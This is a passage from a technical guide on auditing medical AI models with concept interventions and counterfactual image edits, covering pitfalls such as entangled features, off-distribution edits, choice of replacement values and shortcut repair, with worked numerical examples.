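An edit can also change too little, for example by removing only one of several features for the same finding. If five fold features each add 0.3 to a logit and the hospital will tolerate an effect of 0.5, each feature passes when tested alone, even though together they add 1.5, three times the limit.

Finding every feature for a concept is difficult. Kim and colleagues found five features for tissue folds using the same method as for lymphocytes, with 2,000 labelled tiles. The penalty in their classifier tends to keep only one of several features that carry the same information, so the search can miss duplicates. A dictionary may also absorb a narrow concept into a broader feature. If a "fat" feature absorbed folds in fatty tissue, removing the fold features would leave the information about those folds in place.

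Suppressing only the two dominant fold features removed visible folds from more than 80% of 100 test images. If the count was exactly 80, the 95% confidence interval would be about 71% to 87%. The team judged success by looking at images generated from the edited embeddings, so they could have missed traces of a fold that remained in an embedding but didn't show in the image.

A stricter check is to train a new probe to detect the concept in the edited embeddings. The probe should be nonlinear, because linear removal can leave much of the concept behind, as it did with patient sex in the chest X-ray embeddings. The auditor can keep removing features until the probe fails, but each extra feature removed increases the risk of changing other concepts entangled with the target. Folded tissue is darker, for example, so removing everything that predicts a fold may also remove real differences in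 staining. The auditor should report how much of the concept remained and how much the other concepts changed.

Even complete removal of a concept can produce a false null if the model can use another cue instead, as with the tumour model that needed only enlarged nuclei or crowded sheets. A chest X-ray model might likewise identify a hospital by either its laterality marker or the border of its films, so removing the marker alone would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use it. Adding the marker to films that have neither cue would reveal the problem, as would removing both cues together. The auditor has to suspect the other cue, and can start by listing everything that identifies the hospital.

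A substitute cue may become active only after the edit. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites research on language models in which normally inactive components took over after researchers removed another component. Language models also have many layers that could recover a concept. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, replacing the activation at one layer produced less than 2% of the gain from replacing it at all the remaining layers as well. This may be because later layers can still read the original text. It is another reason not to rely on a null result from a single layer.

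### Reconstruction error

An auditor cannot edit anything the dictionary fails to capture. Even a dictionary that explains nearly all the variance in the embeddings may lack a rare finding. Suppose a finding appears on 1% of films and moves the embedding by 3 units. It contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 3² ≈ 0.09 to the variance. If the total variance is 100, a dictionary could omit the finding and still explain 99.9%. If a model had a weight of 2 in that direction, the finding would change its logit by 6, but no edit to the dictionary's features would show this.

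Results on CT and MRI slices confirm that explained variance is a poor guide to how much performance a dictionary retains. Wesp and colleagues' dictionaries explained less of the variance in DINOv3 embeddings (65% to 84%) than in BiomedParse embeddings, but the one they chose for DINOv3 retained 93.0% of its performance at recognising anatomy, compared with 90.2% for BiomedParse. If these percentages are simple ratios of AUCs, they overstate what both dictionaries retained, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. Counting only performance above 0.5, the dictionaries would have retained about 85% for DINOv3 and 78% for BiomedParse.

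To test the discarded part, the auditor can compare the original and rebuilt outputs separately for patients with and without the concept. For example, if rebuilding lowers the logit by 1 in tiles with folds and leaves other tiles unchanged, the discarded part probably contains fold information that the model uses. This check works even with a linear model, where the two ways of writing back an edit always agree. The auditor can then learn a fold vector from the discarded parts of labelled tiles and include it in the intervention.

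### Off-distribution interventions

An edit may also give the model an internal state that no real patient produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common techniques moved internal states away from natural ones: adding an average difference between groups, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and replacing a learned part of the state. Such a change is harmless if the rest of the model doesn't use the unusual part, but it can trigger a pathway that real cases never activate.

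They illustrate this with a small network in which each case is a list of four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$. Three hidden units read the list:

$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network uses their sum as its score and classifies a case as positive if the score is above zero. There are two kinds of positive case, A and B, and two kinds of negative case, C and D. The edit adds the difference between the average positive case and the average negative case, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

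| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D after the edit: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A and B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

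The edit makes both negative cases, C and D, positive. C's whole score comes from $u_3$, which is inactive in every real case, so an auditor who looked only at the output would think the edit had worked and draw a false conclusion about how the network recognises positive cases. D becomes positive through $u_1$, the same unit that identifies A, although Grant and colleagues write as if $u_3$ explained the whole result.

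They propose checking the effect by moving each edited state to the nearest point in the region spanned by real positive cases. Here that point is the average of A and B, where the score is zero, and they take this to confirm that the original effect was an artefact. This is weak evidence, because the average scores zero even though A and B are both positive. The result mostly shows that an average of real states can itself be unrealistic.

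For a small downstream model, the auditor can list the hidden units that an edit activates but no real case does. The auditor can also check whether each edited embedding is farther from its nearest real neighbour than real embeddings usually are from theirs. A linear downstream model has no hidden units to check, but a large edit can still make its output seem to vary more than it does among real patients. Grant and colleagues show that an edit can appear harmless in one context and change the prediction in another, so the auditor should repeat the edit across varied patients.

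The size of the edit matters too. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, the vectors that changed the answers were 77 times the median natural change in one model and 26 times in another. Edits of natural size had little effect. A large edit can therefore show that a model is able to respond, but not that it responds this way to ordinary inputs. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied their vectors to written diagnoses, they used strengths of 0.55 to 1.77 times the typical difference between chapters, which are much easier to defend.

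Even a moderate edit can leave the natural range if the real states lie along a curve. Suppose the activations for different grades of a disease lie on a quarter circle of radius 1, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The midpoint of the straight line between those two points is (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the centre, so no patient's activations lie there. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found this problem in a language model that represented number distributions with different averages and the same spread. Moving the activations in a straight line to change the average produced predictions far from any distribution with that spread, while moving them along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the target.

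*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes how to follow the curve. The auditor fits a curve or surface to real states, changes the position along it, and converts the new position back into an internal state. This method should suit graded findings, such as the severity of osteoarthritis, if there are enough cases at every grade. Otherwise, the auditor can make several small edits and stop if unrelated outputs begin to deteriorate. *Why Steering Works* (2026) bases its account of steering on the assumption that this deterioration grows as an edit moves further from natural states.

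### Directions trained to change the output

Some methods search for whichever direction changes the output most, and the winner may not be one the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen by combining two perpendicular directions of length 1:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

The activation along the disconnected direction differs between cases with and without the concept but doesn't affect the model's output. The activation along the dormant direction can affect the output but is the same in both kinds of case.

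Suppose the two cases differ by 2 along the disconnected direction. Their difference along $v$ is 2/√2 = √2. Copying this difference from one case to the other moves the state by √2 × $v$, which is 1 along each of the disconnected and dormant directions. If the model gives the dormant direction a weight of 3, its logit changes by 3. The auditor would conclude that $v$ carries the concept, even though copying the whole state would not change the logit.

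Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model that had to choose which of two names completed a sentence. The direction appeared to encode a name's position, but it was in a layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests, so the problem doesn't invalidate the whole approach.

The pathway in their example may not be dormant, since two active pathways that normally cancel would give the same result. The team acknowledges this but thinks it unlikely that so many layers contain such pairs. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) mention a published reply that disputes the team's interpretation, and they offer a test that doesn't require resolving the dispute. They use the effect of copying the whole state as a reference because copying involves no training.

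When a small change to a model's activations is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole change. If one part changes the logit by 3 and the whole change moves it by only 1, the remaining parts must change it by −2. In a task with movie reviews, a direction trained to produce the target answer had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the natural effect, most of the excess disappeared. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction represents the concept.

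Their test is harder to apply to patients, because the two reviews differed in only two words, whereas two patients usually differ in many findings. If one patient has an effusion that adds 3 and the other has a lung opacity that adds 2, changing the effusion alone will correctly have a larger effect than changing the whole state. The auditor needs pairs that differ only in the concept, such as a film before and after careful editing. Ordinary dictionary features and concept vectors learned from labelled cases avoid this source of inflation, because they aren't trained to maximise the effect.

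### Choosing a replacement value

To remove a concept, the auditor has to replace its activation with another value. Zero is the obvious choice for a sparse autoencoder feature because the feature is inactive in most real cases. Setting many features to zero at once is less realistic, because it leaves fewer active features than a real case would have. Zero has no special meaning for a position along a concept vector.

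Suppose films with an effusion have a value of 4 along the effusion vector, films without one have a value of 1, and 60% of films in an intensive care dataset show an effusion, so the mean is 2.8. The table gives the change in two models' logits when an auditor replaces a value of 4. One model's logit rises by 1 for every unit along the vector, and the other model adds 3 to its logit whenever the value exceeds 2.

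| Replacement | Linear model | Model with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | −3 |
| Mean of all films (2.8) | −1.2 | 0 |
| Value from a random film, averaged over many draws | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Value from a matched patient without an effusion (1) | −3 | −3 |

Setting the activation to zero exaggerates the effect in the linear model because no real film has that value. Replacing it with the mean doesn't remove the effusion, and in the model with a threshold it falsely shows no effect. Resampling uses the value from a random film, which often has an effusion too, so it measures the effect of losing information about the concept rather than the effect of the concept's absence. The matched value gives the difference between presence and absence in both models.

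The patients should match on findings that affect the concept's activation or the model's response to it, such as age, heart size and the position of the film. Matching helps avoid unnatural combinations of values, which can arise even when each value is realistic. Grant and colleagues give the example of states that fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

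Grant and colleagues train their interventions toward averages of real states that have the desired concept values. In a small artificial task, this reduced the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. But an average can fall between natural groups, as the average of A and B did. Using values from several individual matched patients avoids this and shows how much the result depends on the match. The auditor should copy only the concept's activations, because copying a matched patient's whole state would bring back confounding from every other difference between the patients.

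### Linked concepts

Heart failure often causes pleural effusion, so an auditor who raises "heart failure" has to decide whether "effusion" should rise too. Suppose a model computes its logit for in-hospital death as −2 + heart failure + 2 × effusion, where each finding is 0 if absent and 1 if present. Suppose also that heart failure raises the chance of an effusion from 10% to 60%.

If the auditor holds effusion fixed, adding heart failure raises the logit by 1. This tests whether the model uses its heart failure concept directly. If the auditor lets effusion change with heart failure, the average rise is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. This measures how the prediction would differ if the same patients had heart failure and those of its consequences included in the calculation.

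Whether an extra change in effusion is an error therefore depends on the question. If a heart failure vector also raises effusion by 0.5, the result is wrong as a measure of direct use. It is right as a measure of the wider effect only because 0.5 matches how much the disease raises effusion in patients. The correlation in a dataset may be larger or smaller than that.

The direction of cause also matters. Raising "effusion" should not raise "heart failure", because an effusion caused by pneumonia doesn't give the patient heart failure. An edit based on correlation would raise both. For an edit to carry through to a concept's effects, the auditor needs to state which concepts cause which others and estimate the sizes of those effects from clinical evidence. The auditor can't get this information from the model, which may have learned the correlation without the cause.

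In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, changing one concept score leaves the others fixed. Some newer designs predict concepts one after another, so changing one can alter those predicted later, and the prediction order may not match the causal order. The procedure from Laguna and colleagues is more flexible because the auditor can draw new concept values from any chosen distribution, including one that depends on the patient. An auditor could test the model's direct use of heart failure by changing only that concept, or measure the wider effect by also drawing effusion from its estimated distribution given heart failure.

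Holding everything else fixed can also create an unlikely patient. Heart failure with a clear chest X-ray occurs, but heart failure with no symptoms, a normal heart and normal laboratory results would be hard to interpret. The auditor should check how many real patients have each combination and restrict the direct test to combinations that occur.

### What positive and null results support

| Problem | What a positive result supports | What a null result supports |
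|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | The model uses something the edit changed, perhaps not the named concept | Very little, because opposite effects may cancel |
| Leakage | The model uses the concept's score, including any other information it carries | The model doesn't need that score, but may get the concept from another one |
| Splitting or incomplete removal | The model uses the part removed; its full reliance may be larger | The model can do without the part removed |
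| Redundancy | The concept matters even when the other cues remain | The concept is unnecessary while the other cues remain |
| Reconstruction error | The model uses the part of the concept that the dictionary captured | Nothing about the discarded part |
| Off-distribution intervention | The model can respond to this internal state, but may not do so for real patients | Little until the auditor repeats the test with natural values |
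| Linked concepts, others held fixed | The model uses the concept directly | No direct use in the combinations tested; the concept's consequences may still affect the output |
| Linked concepts, consequences follow | The prediction depends on the concept, its consequences or both, if the causal assumptions are right | No overall effect under those assumptions, though direct and indirect effects may cancel |

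## Confirming a finding by editing the image

In clinical use, a downstream model receives embeddings that a foundation model computes from images, so editing an embedding directly can produce a response that no image would trigger. If an auditor finds that lowering an "ink" activation lowers the predicted risk of melanoma, they should also remove the ink from the photographs, run the whole system on them and check whether the predicted risk still falls.

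### Comparing the two effects

Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the edited one, $E$ for the foundation model and $f$ for the downstream model. The effect of the image edit is

$$\Delta_{\text{image}} = f(E(x')) - f(E(x))$$

To compare the image edit's effect fairly with the internal effect $\Delta_j(v)$, the auditor measures the concept's activation on the edited image and uses that value as $v$. Suppose removing the ink from the image lowers the activation from 5 to 1 and the logit by 2.0. An internal edit from 5 to 1 that lowers the logit by 1.9 agrees well. Setting the activation to 0 might lower the logit by 2.4, but the difference wouldn't count as a disagreement because that edit is larger.

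If the effects disagree, the auditor needs to have a clinician or a separate detector check whether the finding changed in the image, and also needs to find out whether the activation changed with it.

| Finding changed in the image? | Activation changed? | Change in output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Any | The image edit failed, so the test is uninformative |
| Yes | No | Little or none | The concept is misnamed |
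| Yes | No | Large | The concept is misnamed, and the model uses the finding through other features |
| Yes | Yes | Similar to the internal effect | The two tests agree |
| Yes | Yes | Much smaller than the internal effect | The internal edit was unrealistic or also changed another concept |
| Yes | Yes | Much larger than the internal effect | The image edit changed something else, or the named feature captures only part of the finding |

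Agreement between the two tests is convincing only to the extent that they are independent. If lymphocytes usually surround tumour cells in the training slides, a lymphocyte vector and an image generator might both add tumour cells along with the lymphocytes. The two effects would then agree even though both were wrong.

### Editing by hand

For a visible mark, the simplest edit is often best. An auditor can cover a laterality marker with the surrounding background or draw ink on a photograph of skin, as in the purple-dot experiment described earlier. Every pixel outside the edited area stays the same, and anyone can see whether the mark has been removed or added.

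The main danger is that the model responds to the patch itself rather than to the loss of the marker. The auditor can check this by putting a patch of the same size on an empty part of the image. If covering the marker lowers a pneumonia logit by 0.8 and covering an empty corner lowers it by 0.6, the marker probably accounts for only about 0.2.

Hand editing doesn't work for properties that affect the whole image, such as the patient's age or the direction of the X-ray beam. Pasting in a finding from another patient is also risky, because it can change several features at once. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) tried this as a baseline in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*. For each negative image, they found the most similar positive image and pasted in the region responsible for its positive call. In their skin examples, the patch replaced the entire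 lesion, so colour, border and texture all changed together.

### Generating an image with one property changed

An image generator can make changes that nobody could draw by hand, but to confirm a named concept, the auditor needs a generator that takes the property to change as an input. *CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) describes one for breast cancer slides. It draws a tissue tile from a map of five cell types and 16 numbers describing the nuclei and the stain. If the auditor changes one input and starts from the same random noise, the new tile should differ from the original in only that property.

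The team checked whether the tiles contained what they had requested. The cell analyser that supplied the training labels, CellViT++, also chose the best of eight candidate tiles, without access to the audited model's predictions. For a more independent check, the team used two other analysers. The rank correlations between the requested and measured numbers of cells were 0.908 and 0.928. Only one of these two analysers distinguishes cell types, and its correlation for the number of each type was 0.525. An edit that adds cells is therefore more trustworthy than one that adds immune cells specifically.

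Singhal and Rai used the tiles to audit three models that predict breast cancer subtypes. They divided the average effect of four biological changes, such as larger nuclei, by the average effect of two irrelevant ones, stain brightness and rotation. The ratios ranged from 1.07 to 1.28, which they interpret as greater sensitivity to biology. But rotation had much less effect than brightness, which lowered the average for the irrelevant changes. Against brightness alone, the ratios range from 0.79 to 0.92. The results therefore also support a warning that the models may be too sensitive to staining, although the ratios depend on how large each change was. Both tiles in each pair are synthetic, and the team acknowledges that properties it did not model may also change.

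### RadCF: changing one attribute of a chest X-ray

RadCF, released in September 2026, edits a real patient's film. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, trained a generator on 223,414 films from Stanford and adapted it to a second collection, NIH ChestX-ray14. It controls four attributes: age, sex, pleural effusion and view, meaning whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back (AP) or back to front (PA). An edit has three steps:

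1. Compress the film and run the generator backwards, using the film's real attributes, to find the random noise from which it would have drawn that film.
2. Change one attribute, such as AP to PA.
3. Run the generator forwards from the same noise with the new attribute.

The noise should contain everything the four attributes don't determine, such as the shape of the patient's ribs, but the separation is incomplete. In one version of RadCF, a linear probe could still predict the original view from the noise with an AUC of 0.967.

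Nobody has a real film of the same patient at the same moment with one attribute changed, so the team could not compare the edited films with a correct answer. They used four indirect measures instead:

- **Composition:** regenerating the film with no attribute changed should return the original.
- **Reversibility:** changing an attribute and then changing it back should also return the original.
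- **Effectiveness:** separate classifiers should find that the chosen attribute has changed and the others have not.
- **Realism:** the edited films as a group should resemble real ones.

The results for changing effusion show why one measure is not enough. The table compares RadCF with a hierarchical variational autoencoder (HVAE), an older type of generator. The team had fine-tuned the HVAE using feedback from classifiers.

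| Result of changing effusion | RadCF | Fine-tuned HVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion changed, by the team's classifiers | 65.9% | 99.1% |
| Effusion changed, by six public classifiers | 32.0–47.2% | 62.7–76.6% |
| Sex unchanged | 96.8% | 77.1% |
| Average error in age | 5.8 years | 14.7 years |
| Difference from the original after changing back (LPIPS, 0 is identical) | 0.039 | 0.246 |
| Distance from real films (KID × 100) | 0.83 | 12.82 |

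An auditor who looked only at the first row would choose the HVAE, even though it damaged the rest of the film far more. The drop from 99.1% to at most 76.6% also suggests that the HVAE had partly learned to satisfy a particular kind of classifier.

According to the public classifiers, more than half of RadCF's edits failed, which is a problem for anyone auditing the effect of an effusion. If a real effusion adds 2 to a logit but the edit works on only 40% of films and does nothing to the others, the average measured effect will be 0.8. The auditor should report the effect separately for films in which an independent check confirms the change.

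### Detecting a shortcut with RadCF

Changing the view worked much better, with a success rate above 99%, so Xing and colleagues used it to test whether classifiers relied on the view as a shortcut for predicting effusion. They trained classifiers on data with ten levels of association between view and effusion. At the highest level, 81.0% of PA training films showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of AP films. They then switched the view of each test film and counted how often the prediction changed.

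The proportion rose from 11% at the lowest level to 47% at the highest. Flipping, shifting or recolouring the original films did not produce this rise. The AUC on real films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so someone who saw only one of these models could easily have missed the shortcut.

This is good evidence that the test detects increasing reliance on view, but a single change rate is harder to interpret. The lowest level, which the team calls unbiased, still had effusions on 17.9% of PA films and 9.9% of AP films, so some of the 11% may reflect a real shortcut. The edit itself may also account for some of it. In the team's comparison of generators, the effusion label matched the original on 72.6% of films after RadCF changed the view, compared with 80.7% after it changed sex and 82.7% after it changed age. Errors by the effusion classifiers explain many of these mismatches, but the lower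 figure for view suggests that the edit sometimes altered the effusion.

These side effects should be roughly similar at all ten levels, so they can't easily explain the rise. A hospital auditing one product has no such series, but it could run the edited films through a second model trained on data in which view and effusion are unrelated, and compare the change rates. It should also regenerate each film with the view unchanged, which is a better control than flipping or recolouring because it includes any artefacts the generator introduces. Finally, it should check the direction of each change. If the model associates PA films with effusion, changing AP to PA should raise the predicted probability, and the reverse edit should lower it.

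### When experts can't spot the edit

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could spot edited photographs of the retina. Their generator adds or removes signs of diabetic retinopathy, using a classifier's gradients to push the image towards "diseased" or "healthy". Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers had up to 20 seconds per set to pick out the edited photograph from two real ones. They succeeded 36.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 41.1%), compared with 33% expected from guessing. The ophthalmologists found 90.4% of edits made with an older method. Experts did, however, identify the new method's edited OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, more often than chance.

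The test shows that the edited photographs look like real retinas, but it does not show that the edit left the rest of the patient's retina unchanged. Neither of the two real photographs was the original of the edited one, so participants could not have noticed if the generator had moved a blood vessel.

The team faced a trade-off between removing the disease and preserving the retina. Keeping the edited image close to the original sometimes left traces of the lesions, while allowing larger changes removed the lesions but altered the vessels. Participants also spotted images edited to look healthy more easily than those edited to look diseased, possibly because of leftover traces and smoothing. If traces remain, an auditor testing whether lesions are necessary for a prediction could underestimate their effect.

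In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 edited photographs for disease, and were right 81% of the time on the real ones and 78% on the edited ones. The team takes the similar scores as evidence that the edits were clinically meaningful. But the confidence interval for accuracy on the edited photographs runs from about 64% to 88%. The team had also chosen edited photographs that more than five participants in the first test had taken for real, so the result applies to the generator's more realistic images.

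Reaching the chosen prediction with a classifier-guided edit does not confirm a finding, because the classifier's gradients push the image towards that prediction at every step. The evidence is what changed in the image, which a clinician has to identify. The generator also limits which changes are possible. In *MedDiME*, Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed pacemakers from chest X-rays but did not try to add them, because current generators struggle to draw such detailed devices. An auditor could use these edits to test whether a pacemaker is necessary for a prediction, but not whether it is sufficient.

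### Edits built from the classifier's own evidence

Kelly and colleagues object that generated counterfactual images explain one black box with another. An edited image may reflect the audited classifier, but it may also reflect patterns the generator learned from its own training images. The auditor can't easily separate the two.

Their results support the objection. One of the generators they tested turned different brain scans into images that resembled each other much more closely than the originals, so many of the changes probably came from the generator. The retinal study provides another example. Its generator added barely noticeable lesions when guided only by the ordinary classifier. The clear lesions appeared when the team added guidance from a second classifier, trained to resist tiny misleading changes, so a clinician learns less about the ordinary classifier from those lesions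 than the images suggest.

Kelly and colleagues therefore edit images without a generator:

1. For each training image that the classifier calls diseased, a search tool covers different parts of the image to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that call. A stricter version also requires that covering those pixels reverses the call.
2. For a new image that the classifier calls healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased image and collects the pixel values from its set.
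3. It places a rectangle at the corresponding position in the healthy image and moves the pixels inside it towards the collected values in small steps, running the classifier after each one. If the call doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle.
4. Once the call changes, it smooths the edges.

The team tested 560 brain MRI slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions. With the stricter sets, the method changed 85% of the brain predictions within an LPIPS distance of 0.25 and 67% of the skin predictions within 0.48. The two generators usually needed larger changes to the image, although they changed more of the skin predictions when the limit was loose.

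The method removes the generator's prior but requires other choices, including the rectangle's shape and position and the measure of similarity. It keeps the collected pixel values but discards their arrangement, so it can test whether a region's brightness or colour affects the call but is of little use for testing texture or shape. The published algorithm doesn't run the classifier again after smoothing, so an auditor should confirm that the classifier still gives the final image the new call.

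The team argues that an audit doesn't need plausible images, since auditors want to find predictions that change because of a small, medically meaningless edit. That is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but the results are less convincing as evidence of what the model relies on in real patients, because a bright rectangle in a brain scan may produce an internal state that no patient's scan would.

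The method also doesn't start from a named concept. An auditor who suspects ink could restrict the rectangle to the inked skin, then repeat the search with a rectangle of the same size on clean skin. If a much smaller change is enough in the inked area, that supports the suspicion.

### How independent is the check?

Images from Emb2Img, PICASSO's image generator, can show that a concept is misnamed or obviously mixes different findings. But they are only a partly independent check, because Kim and colleagues trained the generator on embeddings from the same foundation model whose representation is being checked.

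Suppose the foundation model gives folded tissue and darkly stained tissue the same embedding, and 90% of the training tiles with that embedding show folds. The generator will usually draw a fold when the auditor increases the feature's activation. A pathologist will call the feature "tissue fold", and running the generated image through the foundation model will return the expected activation. All three checks agree, but the downstream model would respond the same way to dark staining without a fold.

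An unrealistic edit can also produce a plausible picture. The auditor can test for this by running the picture back through the foundation model and comparing the new embedding with the edited one. A large distance means the picture doesn't match the edited embedding that the downstream model received.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also generates images from edited embeddings and includes part of this test. The method counts an edit as verified only if the real classifier changes its decision on the new image and the foundation model's embedding of that image shows that the concept moved in the intended direction. The second condition checks only the direction, so a very small movement would pass.

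The test on railway photographs was more independent than a check with Emb2Img, because the audited classifier used a different foundation model from the dictionary and the generator. An edit could affect the classifier only by visibly changing the image. The images also showed that the label "tracks", which software had given to one feature, was too broad. The feature responded to a central view down a receding track, rather than to rails anywhere in the image.

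Using a second generator helps only if it doesn't share the first one's errors. Xing and colleagues created training images with one version of RadCF and audited the resulting classifiers with another, so that a classifier could not pass the audit just by learning patterns specific to the first generator. But both versions started from the same model pretrained on Stanford films, so they may share some errors.

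Real pairs of images avoid the problem. A clinic can photograph a lesion before and after wiping off the ink, and a laboratory can scan the same slide on two scanners. These pairs are slow to collect and exist for only some findings, but even a few dozen would show whether a generated edit's effect is about the right size.

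## Using concept interventions to correct a model

Suppressing a concept every time a model runs won't necessarily reduce its mistakes, even if an audit has confirmed that the model uses that concept as a shortcut. Suppose a pneumothorax model computes its logit as −3 + 6 × drain, where drain is 1 if the film shows a chest drain and 0 otherwise. An audit would correctly show that the model relies on drains. But suppressing the drain concept would give every patient a logit of −3, and the model would miss every pneumothorax because it never learned to recognize a collapsed lung.

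If the model instead computes −3 + 4 × drain + 4 × collapsed lung, the audit also shows that it relies on drains, but suppressing the drain concept corrects the model. The score for a film with only a drain falls from 1 to −3, which removes a false alarm, and every film with a collapsed lung stays positive.

A repair can also introduce errors, and percentages can hide them. A repair that fixes 20% of 100 missed cancers and breaks 10% of 900 correct detections sounds like an improvement, but it gains 20 cancers and loses 90. The developer should run both versions on the same patients and count the wrong answers that became right, $F$, and the right answers that became wrong, $B$. McNemar's test asks whether the difference could be chance:

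$$z = \frac{F-B}{\sqrt{F+B}}$$

A value beyond about ±2 is unlikely if the repair is as likely to fix an answer as to break one. The developer should count fixed and broken answers separately for patients with and without the disease, since a missed cancer and a false alarm have different consequences.

### Suppressing tissue folds

To test a repair, Kim and colleagues first trained a tumour classifier to rely on a shortcut. Tissue folds were associated with normal tissue in the training data, so the classifier learned to treat a fold as a sign of normal tissue. On validation data with the same bias, its sensitivity (the proportion of tumour samples it detected) averaged 0.990 over ten splits of the data. On a test set where folds were associated with tumour instead, sensitivity fell to 0.612.

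The team then set the five fold features to zero in the test samples and gave the classifier the rebuilt embeddings. Sensitivity rose to 0.950 without any retraining. The classifier now missed 50 of every 1,000 tumour samples, down from 388.

This is good evidence that suppressing a few features can undo a known shortcut, but it is an easy case. The team knew what the shortcut was and had 1,000 labelled examples of folds to help find its features. Folds are also easy to see and give little information about whether the tissue is cancerous. A difference in staining between two hospitals could be harder to correct, because nobody may suspect it, it may be spread across many features, and some of those features may also help identify tumours.

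The result also omits specificity, the proportion of normal samples classified correctly. Suppose a classifier learned only folds and computes its logit as 3 − 6 × fold. On the reversed test set, it misses every tumour sample because they all have folds. Suppressing the folds gives every sample a logit of 3, so sensitivity rises from 0 to 1, but the classifier also labels all normal tissue as tumour.

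The team's classifier used more than folds, since it still detected 61% of the tumours in the reversed set. But the rise to 0.950 could have come with many new false alarms. Normal tissue with folds is most at risk, because the repair removes a cue that was keeping its logit low. A test set that pairs folds with tumour is poorly suited to detecting this problem. A full test would report accuracy for tumour and normal samples, each with and without folds. It would also include the rebuilt but unedited embeddings and a repair that suppresses five unrelated features.

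*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses a simpler version of this test for another shortcut, a timestamp on the image. It runs the repaired model on two test sets, one with the timestamp inserted into every image and one without it. Low accuracy on the first set suggests that the model still uses the shortcut, and a fall in accuracy on the second shows that the repair damaged something else.

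*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) shows how such damage can arise. On an artificial bird benchmark, the vectors for some artefacts overlapped strongly with the directions of the bird classes, so suppressing an artefact pushed images across the decision boundary. The paper proposes suppressing the vector only under certain conditions, such as when the artefact is present. This spares clean images, but the correction then depends on a detector, and any image whose artefact it misses goes uncorrected.

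### Correcting missed hazards in triage

In the tissue-fold experiment, the repair removed a cue that the model should not have used. Basu and colleagues tried the harder task of getting language models to act on information they already represented. Their 400 triage cases included 144 hazards, and they tested four methods of recovering the hazards that the models had missed.

The first method overwrote the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard in Steerling-8B, a language model with 33,732 built-in medical concepts. The other three methods used Qwen 2.5 7B. One method set 20 sparse autoencoder features to the levels typical of detected hazards. The other two, activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", added the average difference between the internal states for detected and missed hazards. They added it only one layer apart, so they are nearly the same method.

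| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
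| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Qwen: separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

The Steerling rows cover only hazards a physician wrote for the study. The 17 fixes came from setting hazard concepts to zero, but weakening a model's representation of danger shouldn't help it notice danger, and intervening on random concepts worked at least as well.

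Some of the Steerling changes may come from random sampling rather than the edits. The team generated its baseline answers with random sampling and describes switching to deterministic answers only for the patching and vector experiments. If a model flagged every hazard with the same probability, 47/132 or about 36%, running it again without any edit would fix about 30 of the 85 misses and break about 30 of the 47 detections. Editing random concepts fixed 26 misses and broke 29 detections. The overwritten concepts also had an average activation of only about 0.05, so setting them to zero was a small edit. Rerunning the unedited model would show how much of the change is sampling noise.

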